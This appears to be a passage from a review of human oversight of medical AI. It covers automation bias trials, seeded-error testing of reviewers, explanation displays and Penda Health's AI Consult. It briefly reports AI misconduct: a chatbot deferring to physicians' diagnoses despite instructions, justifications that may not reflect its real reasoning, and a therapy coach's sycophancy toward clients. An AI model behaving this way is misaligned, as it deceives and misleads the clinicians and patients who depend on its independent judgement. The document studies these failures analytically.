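*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual resources. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive error-free recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

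Three physicians who did not know the groups scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The preprint reports these results:

| | Correct advice | Wrong advice in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

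The second group's averages include three cases with correct advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group put the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. Some of these physicians may have avoided the errors because they never saw them. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial was small, with 22 people in each group, and it used written cases with no patient to examine. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, but the results cover only 44. Losing even a few people matters in a trial this small.

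A bigger problem is that the trial had no group without AI advice. The gap between the groups therefore combines any harm from wrong advice with the help that correct advice gave the other group. On the same assumption as before, the second group's reasoning score was also about 62% in the three cases with errors. If unaided physicians would have scored 62% on those cases too, the wrong advice did no harm, and its recipients only missed out on help. That seems unlikely, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below baseline.

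In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information from any source has this effect. A physician who reads a respected colleague's incorrect referral letter might make mistakes just as often. The trial can't rule this out, because all of its wrong advice came from ChatGPT.

A study to separate the two explanations would need to give physicians the same correct and incorrect advice, telling half that it came from AI and half that it came from a senior colleague. If people are especially deferential to machines, wrong advice should lower scores more when it is attributed to AI. If scores drop equally, Zwaan and colleagues are right. Another group with no advice would show how much of the drop is harm caused by the wrong advice. The mammogram experiment suggests that such labelling is feasible, since the radiologists believed the suggestions came from AI. But comparing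 two drops as precisely as Qazi and colleagues measured one would take about four times as many physicians, or 176, plus the group without advice.

Knowing whether doctors would accept the same errors from a colleague helps in choosing a remedy, though it makes no difference to a patient who receives the wrong drug. Lessons about the weaknesses of language models would help most if the problem is specific to AI, whereas asking reviewers to write down their own diagnosis before seeing the draft could help in either case. A later study by Qazi's group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested another remedy, a behavioural nudge, with 72 physicians.

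### Planting known errors in ordinary work

Trials like these show how volunteers handle invented cases, but a clinic needs to know how well its own reviewers catch errors in routine work. Asking reviewers how well they do isn't enough. Life.hu's *A technológia árnyoldala* (2026) reports a study of 111 inexperienced medical students in which misleading AI explanations lowered accuracy, and the students' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

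The clinic can instead use seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real outputs to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports do something similar when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Biro and colleagues planted errors in patient portal drafts during a simulation, but a clinic would plant them during normal work.

The clinic first has to choose which errors to plant, starting with those that would do most harm, such as a missing allergy, a tenfold overdose or a reply that leaves out "go to the emergency department now". It should use mistakes that audits have found in the system's own drafts, because errors made up by a tester will probably be easy to spot. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a pilot study of 356 AI-drafted notes, of which 18% left something out and 11.5% contained invented content. A test that planted only invented content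 would therefore miss omissions, which were more common.

Some of the planted errors should also be subtle. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited summaries of hospital stays, some drafted by AI and some by physicians. Senior physicians judged that the AI-drafted summaries still contained slightly more invented content after editing. They traced many of these errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. A planted error could be a statement that a patient's rash appeared before she started an antibiotic, when in the record it appeared afterwards.

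Reviewers should know that the clinic runs such tests, but not which drafts are part of one. The planted errors also need to be rare, because reviewers who meet an error in every third draft will soon become more careful than usual, and the clinic will overestimate how many errors they catch. Half of the recommendations in one arm of the Qazi trial were wrong, as were 30% of the later mammogram suggestions, whereas only 5.3% of the notes in the pilot study had an error that could cause serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected.

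Planting errors to test reviewers can put patients at risk. The safest method is to use invented patients, or old messages that someone has already answered, and to make it technically impossible to send the drafts with planted errors. The reviewer might still act on an error in other ways, such as ringing the patient or ordering a blood test because of a false result showing dangerously high potassium. The software should therefore tell her that the case was a test as soon as she approves the draft, corrects it or starts to act on it.

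Suppose a clinic's AI writes 1,000 drafts, of which 50 contain a harmful error. If the reviewer catches 60% of harmful errors, the number she misses is

1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.60) = 20

The clinic's 60% is an estimate. If it comes from 18 catches among 30 seeded errors, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 75%, so she could be missing 12 to 29 of the 50. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either way would take more than 90 seeded errors.

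The clinic also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects nearly every draft would catch nearly all the seeded errors but be of little use. If the reviewer needlessly edits 5% of the 950 safe drafts, that adds about 48 edits, some of which may introduce mistakes.

One round of testing is a poor guide to how reviewers will do after a year of mostly good drafts, so the clinic should repeat it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share of errors caught, it would need nearly 100 seeded errors in each round. Ten reviewers could check ten errors each, but ten are far too few to judge any one reviewer. Disciplining reviewers over their scores would also give them a reason to warn one another about the test cases.

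Even a large test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. The clinic still needs to read a random sample of drafts a second time to find the others.

### Whether reviewers lose their own skill

A reviewer may also get worse at the underlying clinical task because the AI now does most of it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

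A 2025 Polish study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four centres introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this fall is about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But the researchers could not show that AI caused the fall, as Life.hu notes. They did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so anything else that changed at about the same time, such as the mix of patients or the number of examinations each doctor had to do, could have contributed. Even if AI was responsible, the researchers could not tell whether the doctors had lost skill or had become used to looking less carefully because the software usually pointed things out. If they had only become less careful, they might recover after a few weeks without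 it.

A Norwegian study from 2026 followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and found no significant change in how they performed without AI. With that many examinations, a fall as large as the Polish one would probably have been visible, unless the doctors did only a small share of them without AI. But 13 doctors is a small group, and doctors elsewhere may respond differently. The two studies make loss of skill a reasonable worry, though nobody has confirmed it yet. Both also concern a visual skill, so their findings may not apply to a therapist who reads chatbot transcripts.

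A clinic can look for the problem by occasionally giving reviewers a case with no AI output and comparing their answers with an agreed answer. This also helps the clinic interpret the seeded-error results. If reviewers catch fewer planted errors but do as well as before on unaided cases, they have probably stopped reading carefully, and shorter review sessions might help. If both results fall, the reviewers may need to practise without the AI.

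### Comparing the team with the better of the two

Reviewers could catch many errors and still make the results worse overall by changing outputs that were right. To find out whether review helps, researchers have to measure the performance of the AI alone, the human alone and the two together.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that experiments with different scales can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval of −0.39 to −0.07). The second baseline is demanding, and it is slightly unfair because the better of two scores in a small experiment will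 be partly due to luck.

People and AI working together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it.

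These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI and again found that human-AI teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35 across 54 experiments, or −0.20 without the outliers). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its exact size.

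Evidence from medicine alone is much thinner. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies. Clinicians with a language model scored 4.9 points higher than clinicians alone on combined measures of diagnosis and treatment, but this estimate rests on two studies, and a new study could plausibly find a difference anywhere from −32 to +41 points. Clinicians with a model did not always beat the model alone. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports a newer meta-analysis, which also found that language models improve diagnostic accuracy, but by much less than the industry claims.

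In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the correct kidney diagnosis in their top three 37.2% of the time unaided and 57.5% of the time with AI. GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time. Clinicians rarely abandoned a correct answer because of the AI. They apparently lost more accuracy by not adopting its correct suggestions.

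Combining humans and AI may work better for writing than for making decisions. In the 2024 meta-analysis, human-AI teams did significantly better at creating content than at making decisions, relative to the better of the human or AI alone. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* gives a small medical example from end-of-life care. Healthcare professionals gave 85.4% of the physician-revised drafts a high score for medical validity, compared with 64.6% of texts by physicians alone and 53.3% of texts by AI alone.

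Most of the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues combined in 2024 may also have tested people under poor conditions. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) report that only ten of the 74 papers used experiments in which participants were told whether their answers were right. Human–AI teams did somewhat better in those ten, but no study randomly assigned people to get feedback, so the difference could have other causes. The result still fits Mackworth's finding, and it is a good reason to tell reviewers immediately whether they caught a seeded error.

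Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and three colleagues, who go further and argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians, keeping humans in the loop will probably make its performance worse. One of the four runs an AI healthcare company, and another has investments in it and in OpenAI. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. As with g-AMIE, comparisons of average accuracy can also miss the rare disasters that a reviewer prevents. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which reviewed 140 studies, found that most measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

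Still, simple arithmetic supports part of their argument. Let h be the share of drafts with a harmful error, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and a the share of safe drafts into which she introduces a new harmful error. Review reduces the number of harmful drafts only if

h × c > (1 − h) × a

In the earlier example, the reviewer catches 30 of the 50 harmful drafts. If she also introduces harmful errors into 1% of the 950 safe ones, she adds about 10 harmful messages, so patients receive about 30 instead of 50. If a better model makes only five harmful errors in 1,000 drafts, the same reviewer catches three and adds about 10, so patients receive about 12 harmful messages instead of five.

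Nobody knows whether 1% is realistic, because tests of reviewers usually count only the errors they miss. In the g-AMIE study, edits made diagnoses worse more often than better, which suggests that editing can cause harm. A seeded-error test should therefore include some drafts the clinic knows are safe, and a second clinician should check the edited versions for new mistakes.

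## Deciding what to show the clinician, and when

A reviewer who misses planted errors may be tired or hurried, or the screen may show nothing she can check the draft against. Developers often respond by adding an explanation, which is useful only if it helps her tell wrong drafts from right ones.

### Four things a screen can show

Suppose the hypothetical clinic's chatbot drafts the message telling the girl to skip tonight's tablet because she feels sleepy. Her therapist could see any of four things beside the draft.

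An explanation of the model's calculation would highlight the words in the girl's message that most influenced the draft, such as "sleepy" and "tablet". For a risk score, it would list the facts that raised or lowered the number, and for a scan, it would colour the parts of the image that most affected the result. Such explanations can expose a model that relies on something irrelevant, but in this case the highlighted words look sensible even though the advice is dangerous.

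A reason written by a language model might be that drowsiness is a common side effect and missing one dose rarely matters. A link to source evidence would open the drug's leaflet at the warning against stopping suddenly. A confidence signal would be a number or colour, such as 88% or an amber light. Only the link would show the therapist the mistake directly. A low confidence signal could at most prompt her to check more carefully.

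Links to sources suit claims about a patient's record or a published guideline, because the clinician can compare the claim with its source. They don't show what a draft left out. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that claimed a patient had a fever. When a physician objected that the case description mentioned no fever, the chatbot conceded that 99.6°F (37.6°C) was too low to count as one. g-AMIE's review screen makes such checks easy by showing the transcript beside the note.

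Written reasons are harder to judge. A language model produces both a diagnosis and its justification by continuing the text, so a justification written after the diagnosis only has to fit that diagnosis. The model will usually defend a wrong diagnosis just as fluently if asked. Having it write the reasoning first can help, because it then continues from that reasoning to the diagnosis, but the text may still omit whatever decided the diagnosis. In Everett and colleagues' study, the chatbot was sometimes influenced by a physician's diagnoses when it was shown them, even though its instructions were to disregard them. Its written reasons would probably have cited the patient's symptoms rather than the physician's opinion.

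A clinician can still check that the facts in the model's stated reason are in the record and that the conclusion follows from them, but she shouldn't assume the reason describes how the model reached its answer.

### Explanations beside wrong recommendations

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an August 2019 experiment in which 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician made five choices unaided and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations and made a third of them wrong, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease linked to high blood pressure. Five experts had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient. A clinician scored 1 for choosing a drug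 the experts considered best, 0.5 for a fair choice and 0 for a poor one.

Unaided clinicians averaged 0.357. The table shows their scores with recommendations.

| What accompanied the recommendation | Correct recommendation | Incorrect recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A statement that it came from the patient's diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history that influenced the model | 0.397 | 0.262 |
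| Experts' prescribing rules relevant to the patient | 0.390 | 0.327 |

A helpful explanation would raise the scores in the last column without lowering those in the middle one, and none clearly did. The four facts are the usual kind of explanation for such models. When clinicians saw these facts with a wrong recommendation, they scored significantly worse than they did unaided. Their score of 0.262 was also lower than the 0.298 for a wrong recommendation with no explanation, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that the facts did not protect clinicians from bad advice, but it does not show whether they made the advice more harmful.

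When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians did best with the prescribing rules, though again the difference could be due to chance. The rules gave them something to check the recommendation against, such as that a sedating drug suits a patient who can't sleep. Clinicians were about equally confident whatever the screen showed, and found the recommendations about equally helpful whichever explanation came with them.

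Some participants may not have tried very hard. The researchers recruited them through social media over two days and paid each a $20 gift card. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, close to what picking at random from 24 drugs would produce.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested image explanations from models they had deliberately biased. If a model diagnoses pneumonia partly from signs of old age, a map that highlights the patient's bones instead of the lungs could alert a clinician who knows what to look for. *An Exploratory Study*, a paper on AI and urological images, reports that clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when the AI was biased against groups such as elderly or obese patients.

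Later research gives little reason to rely on such maps. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map raised it to 88.5%, but that gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and it might have come from looking at the scans again, because the neurosurgeons saw the map last.

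### Whether written reasons help

Written reasons did better in a larger experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and a scan. One group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked unaided, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only the diagnosis.

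Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the brief output. With the ranked list, they gave GPT-4's wrong first choice 80% of the time. GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in each format, so the comparison is rough.

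GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%), which explains part of the gain. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this difference in accuracy. The advantage disappeared when they kept only cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, but they point out that this excludes the cases in which help mattered most.

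Perhaps the reasoning mainly persuaded radiologists to accept correct diagnoses. That would be useful with a model that is usually right, but it would not help a reviewer whose job is to find its errors.

### A traffic light from three other models

A confidence signal can come from models other than the one that gave the advice. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light signal. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

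Physicians who saw both cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If real, this is a useful gain, about half the gap between correct and partly wrong advice in Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial, but the lower end of the interval would be a very small benefit. The trial tested the two cues together, so it is unclear whether the traffic light or the benchmark figure was responsible. The registry entry gives a planned sample size of 50. Unless the researchers chose a larger number before seeing any results, the finding is somewhat less certain than the interval suggests.

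The traffic light can warn of an error only if at least one of the three models recognises it. The researchers deliberately inserted the errors in these recommendations, so the checking models had no particular reason to share them. Language models are more likely to share real errors because they learn from much of the same text. If a treatment guideline changed recently and most of that text predates the change, ChatGPT and all three checking models may favour the old drug, and the light will be green.

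Suppose ChatGPT makes 100 errors and each checking model overlooks 20 of them. If the models overlook errors independently, all three will overlook the same error about once (100 × 0.2³ = 0.8). But if outdated text causes all three to overlook the same 15 errors, at least 15 wrong recommendations will get a green light. A physician who has learned to rely on the light may check those 15 less carefully than she would without it.

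Averaging can also hide a warning. If the models rate a recommendation 95%, 90% and 25%, a physician who sees only the 70% average can't tell that one rating was much lower. The low rating may come from the only model that factored in the patient's kidney disease. The screen could instead show all three ratings, or just the lowest.

To measure the harm from shared errors, researchers would need to collect real mistakes that all three models endorse. They could then compare how often physicians catch these mistakes with a green light and with no light.

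### Whether the physician or the AI should go first

A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may stop thinking of alternatives. Everett and colleagues tested whether the order matters by giving 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, physicians wrote down their own answers before the AI responded, and could then revise them. The AI could also summarize where the two opinions agreed and differed.

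Physicians averaged 75% unaided, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians did 8.9 points better when the AI went first (95% interval 1.1 to 16). They also took about 10.5 minutes per case instead of 11.5, though that difference was not statistically significant.

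The unaided score came from the answers the second group gave before seeing the AI's opinion. After seeing it, the group scored higher on diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lower in 12. Some of the group's improvement may have come from thinking about the case again.

These results don't settle which order is safer. The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians usually gained by following it. With a less accurate AI, the same willingness to follow it would have lowered their scores. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show which order helps physicians notice when the AI is wrong.

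Letting the physician go first created a different problem, because the AI was then more likely to repeat her diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when she had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. An AI that has read the physician's answer gives a poor second opinion, since her answer may have influenced its own. The software could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, and hiding the result until she has written hers. Agreement between the two would then be better evidence that both are right.

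### Checking the clinician's decision

Clinicians in a busy clinic don't have time to write down a full answer for every patient and compare it with the AI's. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that interrupts only when it finds a problem. Most of the company's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. The clinical officer examines the patient and makes her own decisions, while GPT-4o checks her notes in the background. If it finds no problems, she sees a green tick. A yellow bell signals moderate concerns, which she can read or ignore. A red alert pops up for serious concerns, and she has to acknowledge it before continuing, but she can keep her decision.

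Penda had to experiment with when AI Consult gives feedback. Clinical officers had to ask an earlier version for it, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinical officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. AI Consult now runs whenever the clinical officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and responds in under three seconds on average. Early testers also got too many red alerts about incomplete histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those alerts.

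*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits in which Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinical officers in 15 clinics. Doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved the tool. In visits after the first month, which gave clinical officers time to get used to the tool, the doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that about 49% of visits in the AI group had a treatment error, compared with about 57% in the group without it.

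The doctors could judge only what was in the notes. AI Consult prompted clinical officers to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping. Two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error (kappa was 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors.

The colours were a useful but imperfect guide to where the errors were.

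| Final colour for that part of the visit | Diagnosis wrong | Treatment wrong | Tests wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |

Errors in diagnosis and treatment were about twice as common with red as with green, but the colour made no difference for the choice of tests. Even with a green tick, doctors considered a third of the treatments wrong. Some of those judgments may reflect disagreement between doctors, but a clinical officer shouldn't read green as confirmation. GPT-4o also sees the officer's diagnosis before judging it, so it may agree too readily, as Everett and colleagues' chatbot sometimes did.

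AI Consult made little difference to diagnosis and treatment in its first month. Clinical officers who could see red alerts left them unresolved about as often as colleagues whose alerts the software hid. Penda then coached the officers in the AI group and showed each of them how they compared with their peers. The share of their visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group with hidden alerts. During the first month, an infant with fever and low blood oxygen died after several red alerts that the clinical officer may never have seen.

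### What happened to Penda's patients

In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said about a week later that they weren't feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and staff had answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then measured outcomes more carefully in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Treatment failures, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned trip to hospital or a missed diagnosis, occurred in 2.2% of patients when clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% when they did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower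 with AI Consult, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that patients did better.

The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, because the researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures. Detecting a 13% fall in failures, the same as the fall in treatment errors in the earlier study, would take more than 40,000 patients in each group. The earlier study also ended only four days before this one began, so some clinical officers in the comparison group may already have learned from AI Consult.

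Doctors found treatment errors in about half of visits in Penda's records, but only 2% of patients had a treatment failure, so most of these errors evidently do no visible harm within two weeks. Some missed diagnoses take longer to cause harm. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's heart that she says she would have missed on any other day. She credits AI Consult, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent the child home, a 14-day follow-up might have recorded no failure. One case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that some benefits would take a much longer trial to detect.

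The trial did find better notes. In 2,000 reviewed visits, the odds that experts considered the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate were about 70% higher with AI Consult. Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinical officers followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The experts thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716 cases, so in at least 484 of those the officer had followed some of the advice, perhaps often leaving out the part that mattered.

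OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial, which the Gates Foundation funded. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### Comparing the displays

| Display | What the clinician can verify | Time it takes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the calculation | Whether the model relied on something irrelevant | Short to read, but she still has to check the advice | Jacobs and colleagues found no protection from wrong advice; image maps added little for neurosurgeons |
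| Written reason | Whether the stated facts are true and the conclusion follows | About 45 seconds to read, compared with 15 for a brief answer | One experiment found higher accuracy, but no clear improvement in rejecting wrong advice |
| Link to source evidence | Whether the record or guideline supports a particular claim | Opening and reading the source | g-AMIE's screen included the transcript, but nobody tested it separately |
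| Traffic light from other models | Nothing directly; it only indicates where to look | A glance, plus any checking it prompts | One trial with planted errors, which tested it together with a benchmark figure |
| AI opinion first | The AI's answer, although it may already have shaped her own | About 10.5 minutes per written case | One trial, with better average scores and no planted errors |
| AI opinion second | Where her own answer differs from the AI's | About 11.5 minutes per written case | The same trial; the AI often echoed the physician |
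| Check on her decision | The specific concern in the alert | Visits were 3.4 minutes longer in the 2025 study; the median was 11 minutes in both groups of the later trial | Two large studies in real clinics, with better-rated care but no proven benefit to patients |

A clinic could combine some of these by having software compare the chatbot's drafts about medication with the drug's leaflet and interrupt the therapist only when the two conflict. The software would show her the draft beside the leaflet's warning, so she could check the problem in a few seconds, which she can't do with a red light alone. The clinic could test this by planting the same errors in drafts with and without the comparison. It should include some errors the software is known to miss, to find out whether therapists read less carefully when no warning appears.

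## Using clinicians' corrections to update the system

A therapist who deletes a dangerous sentence from a chatbot's draft protects one patient. The developer has to change the system to stop the chatbot from writing the same sentence to the next patient, and some changes are much easier to undo than others.

### What a developer can change

If the therapist in the invented clinic reports the draft that told the girl to skip her tablet, the developer could add a rule to the chatbot's instructions, send more medication questions to a reviewer, add a criterion to the model judge's rubric, or retrain the chatbot's model. Retraining changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output.

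| What changes | Time needed, without testing | How to undo it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Minutes | Restore the old text | The new rule may affect unrelated replies |
| Threshold for a flag | Minutes | Restore the old number | Fewer false alarms usually mean more missed cases |
| Model judge's rubric | Hours or days, because clinicians have to check the new scores | Restore the old rubric and rescore | Old and new scores are no longer comparable |
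| Model weights | Days or weeks | Reload a saved copy | Behaviour may change on any topic |

A new rubric changes which conversations score badly and therefore reach a reviewer, but it doesn't change the chatbot's replies. Retraining is the hardest change to check, because a thousand corrected messages about medication could also alter how the chatbot talks about grief. Adapters reduce this problem a little. Ebrahimi, Sahay and colleagues (2026), in *Federated foundation models for psychiatry*, describe them as small trainable modules that developers insert into a model while leaving the rest frozen. A developer who regrets the change can remove the adapter.

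*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* points out that a model's performance can deteriorate because a hospital changed how it stores data, in which case repairing the data may be enough to fix the problem without updating the model.

### Grow Therapy's two corrections

Grow Therapy's reviewers found that its safety model was overestimating the danger of panic-like symptoms. The system interrupted conversations with clients who needed help calming down and sent them to crisis resources. The company recalibrated the thresholds. Scult and colleagues say a later evaluation confirmed that the system made fewer needless interruptions and still detected real danger as well as before.

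They give no figures for either claim. The number of real crises in the evaluation matters most, because a small test can easily miss a loss of sensitivity. If the new thresholds missed one crisis in ten, a test with 20 crises would have a 12% chance of finding no misses. Raising a threshold can only remove flags, so clinicians could check for missed crises with less work by reading only the conversations that the old threshold flagged and the new one doesn't. Any crisis in those conversations is one the change would have missed.

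Reviewers also noticed that the coach took clients' side in disputes. It accepted their descriptions of other people and didn't help them consider their own part in the conflict. Scult and colleagues traced this partly to the coach's memory. As the client's version of events accumulated there over many turns, the coach's replies increasingly matched the client's emotions. The company shortened the memory so that the coach received less of the earlier conversation, and a later evaluation found "a measurable improvement" in its score for avoiding sycophancy.

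Scult and colleagues don't report how large the improvement was, or whether clinicians or a model judge scored it. They also don't say what the coach lost. For example, a client might mention early on that her husband has hit her, then return an hour later to an argument about money. If the coach no longer has the first remark, it could encourage her to see his side.

Even so, these were good faults to correct, because a clinician could describe each one in a sentence and a developer could connect it to a setting.

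### Retraining on therapists' decisions

Changing a model's weights usually takes many corrections. *eXplainable AI in Personalized Mental Healthcare*, by Councyl, NiceDay and Deeploy, describes an attempt to collect them. Therapists at NiceDay, a Dutch online mental health service, each have 30 to 40 clients and may have only half an hour a day to support them between sessions. The three companies built a tool that ranks clients by how much they seem to need attention and gives three reasons for each suggestion. Therapists can mark whether they would follow the suggestion and whether the reasons helped.

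NiceDay had no records of which clients therapists had contacted between sessions, or whether contact had been necessary. The companies therefore asked therapists to make decisions about invented clients and trained separate models for the beginning, middle and end of treatment. Therapists then judged 270 real, anonymised cases, first unaided and later with the model's recommendation. The companies added the second set of decisions to the training data.

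| Stage of treatment | Accuracy before and after retraining | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 70%, then 68% | 67%, then 69% | 73%, then 70% |
| Middle | 64%, then 60% | 63%, then 60% | 69%, then 61% |
| End | 72%, then 73% | 78%, then 75% | 64%, then 72% |

Retraining made no clear difference. Each stage had only 90 real cases, and all the changes were within the normal variation between test runs. The old and new models also weren't tested on the same kind of data. The companies tested the old models on real cases, but they presumably tested the new ones on the mixed data, about two-thirds of which came from invented clients. "Accuracy" here means agreement with therapists, so even a clear gain wouldn't have shown that the tool picked the clients who benefited from a call.

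### How successful treatment corrupts the data

Models that predict what will happen to a patient have a more serious problem. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients as high risk, and 20% of them would have a crisis within a year without extra care. Clinicians phone them and bring their appointments forward, which halves the rate to 10% and prevents 100 crises.

The developer then retrains the model on the new records. These contain 1,000 patients with every sign of high risk, only 10% of whom had a crisis, so the new model estimates their risk at 10%. If the clinic only flags patients whose estimated risk is at least 15%, it stops flagging and calling this group. Their crisis rate returns to 20%, and 100 more people have a crisis. The next retraining would raise the estimate again, so the clinic could alternate between helping these patients and overlooking them.

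Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call a model a victim of its own success when clinicians act on its predictions and prevent the outcomes it predicted. They recommend measuring how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations. If the model seems to overestimate risk and clinicians usually follow it, their treatment may be working. If they mostly ignore it, the model is more likely to be wrong.

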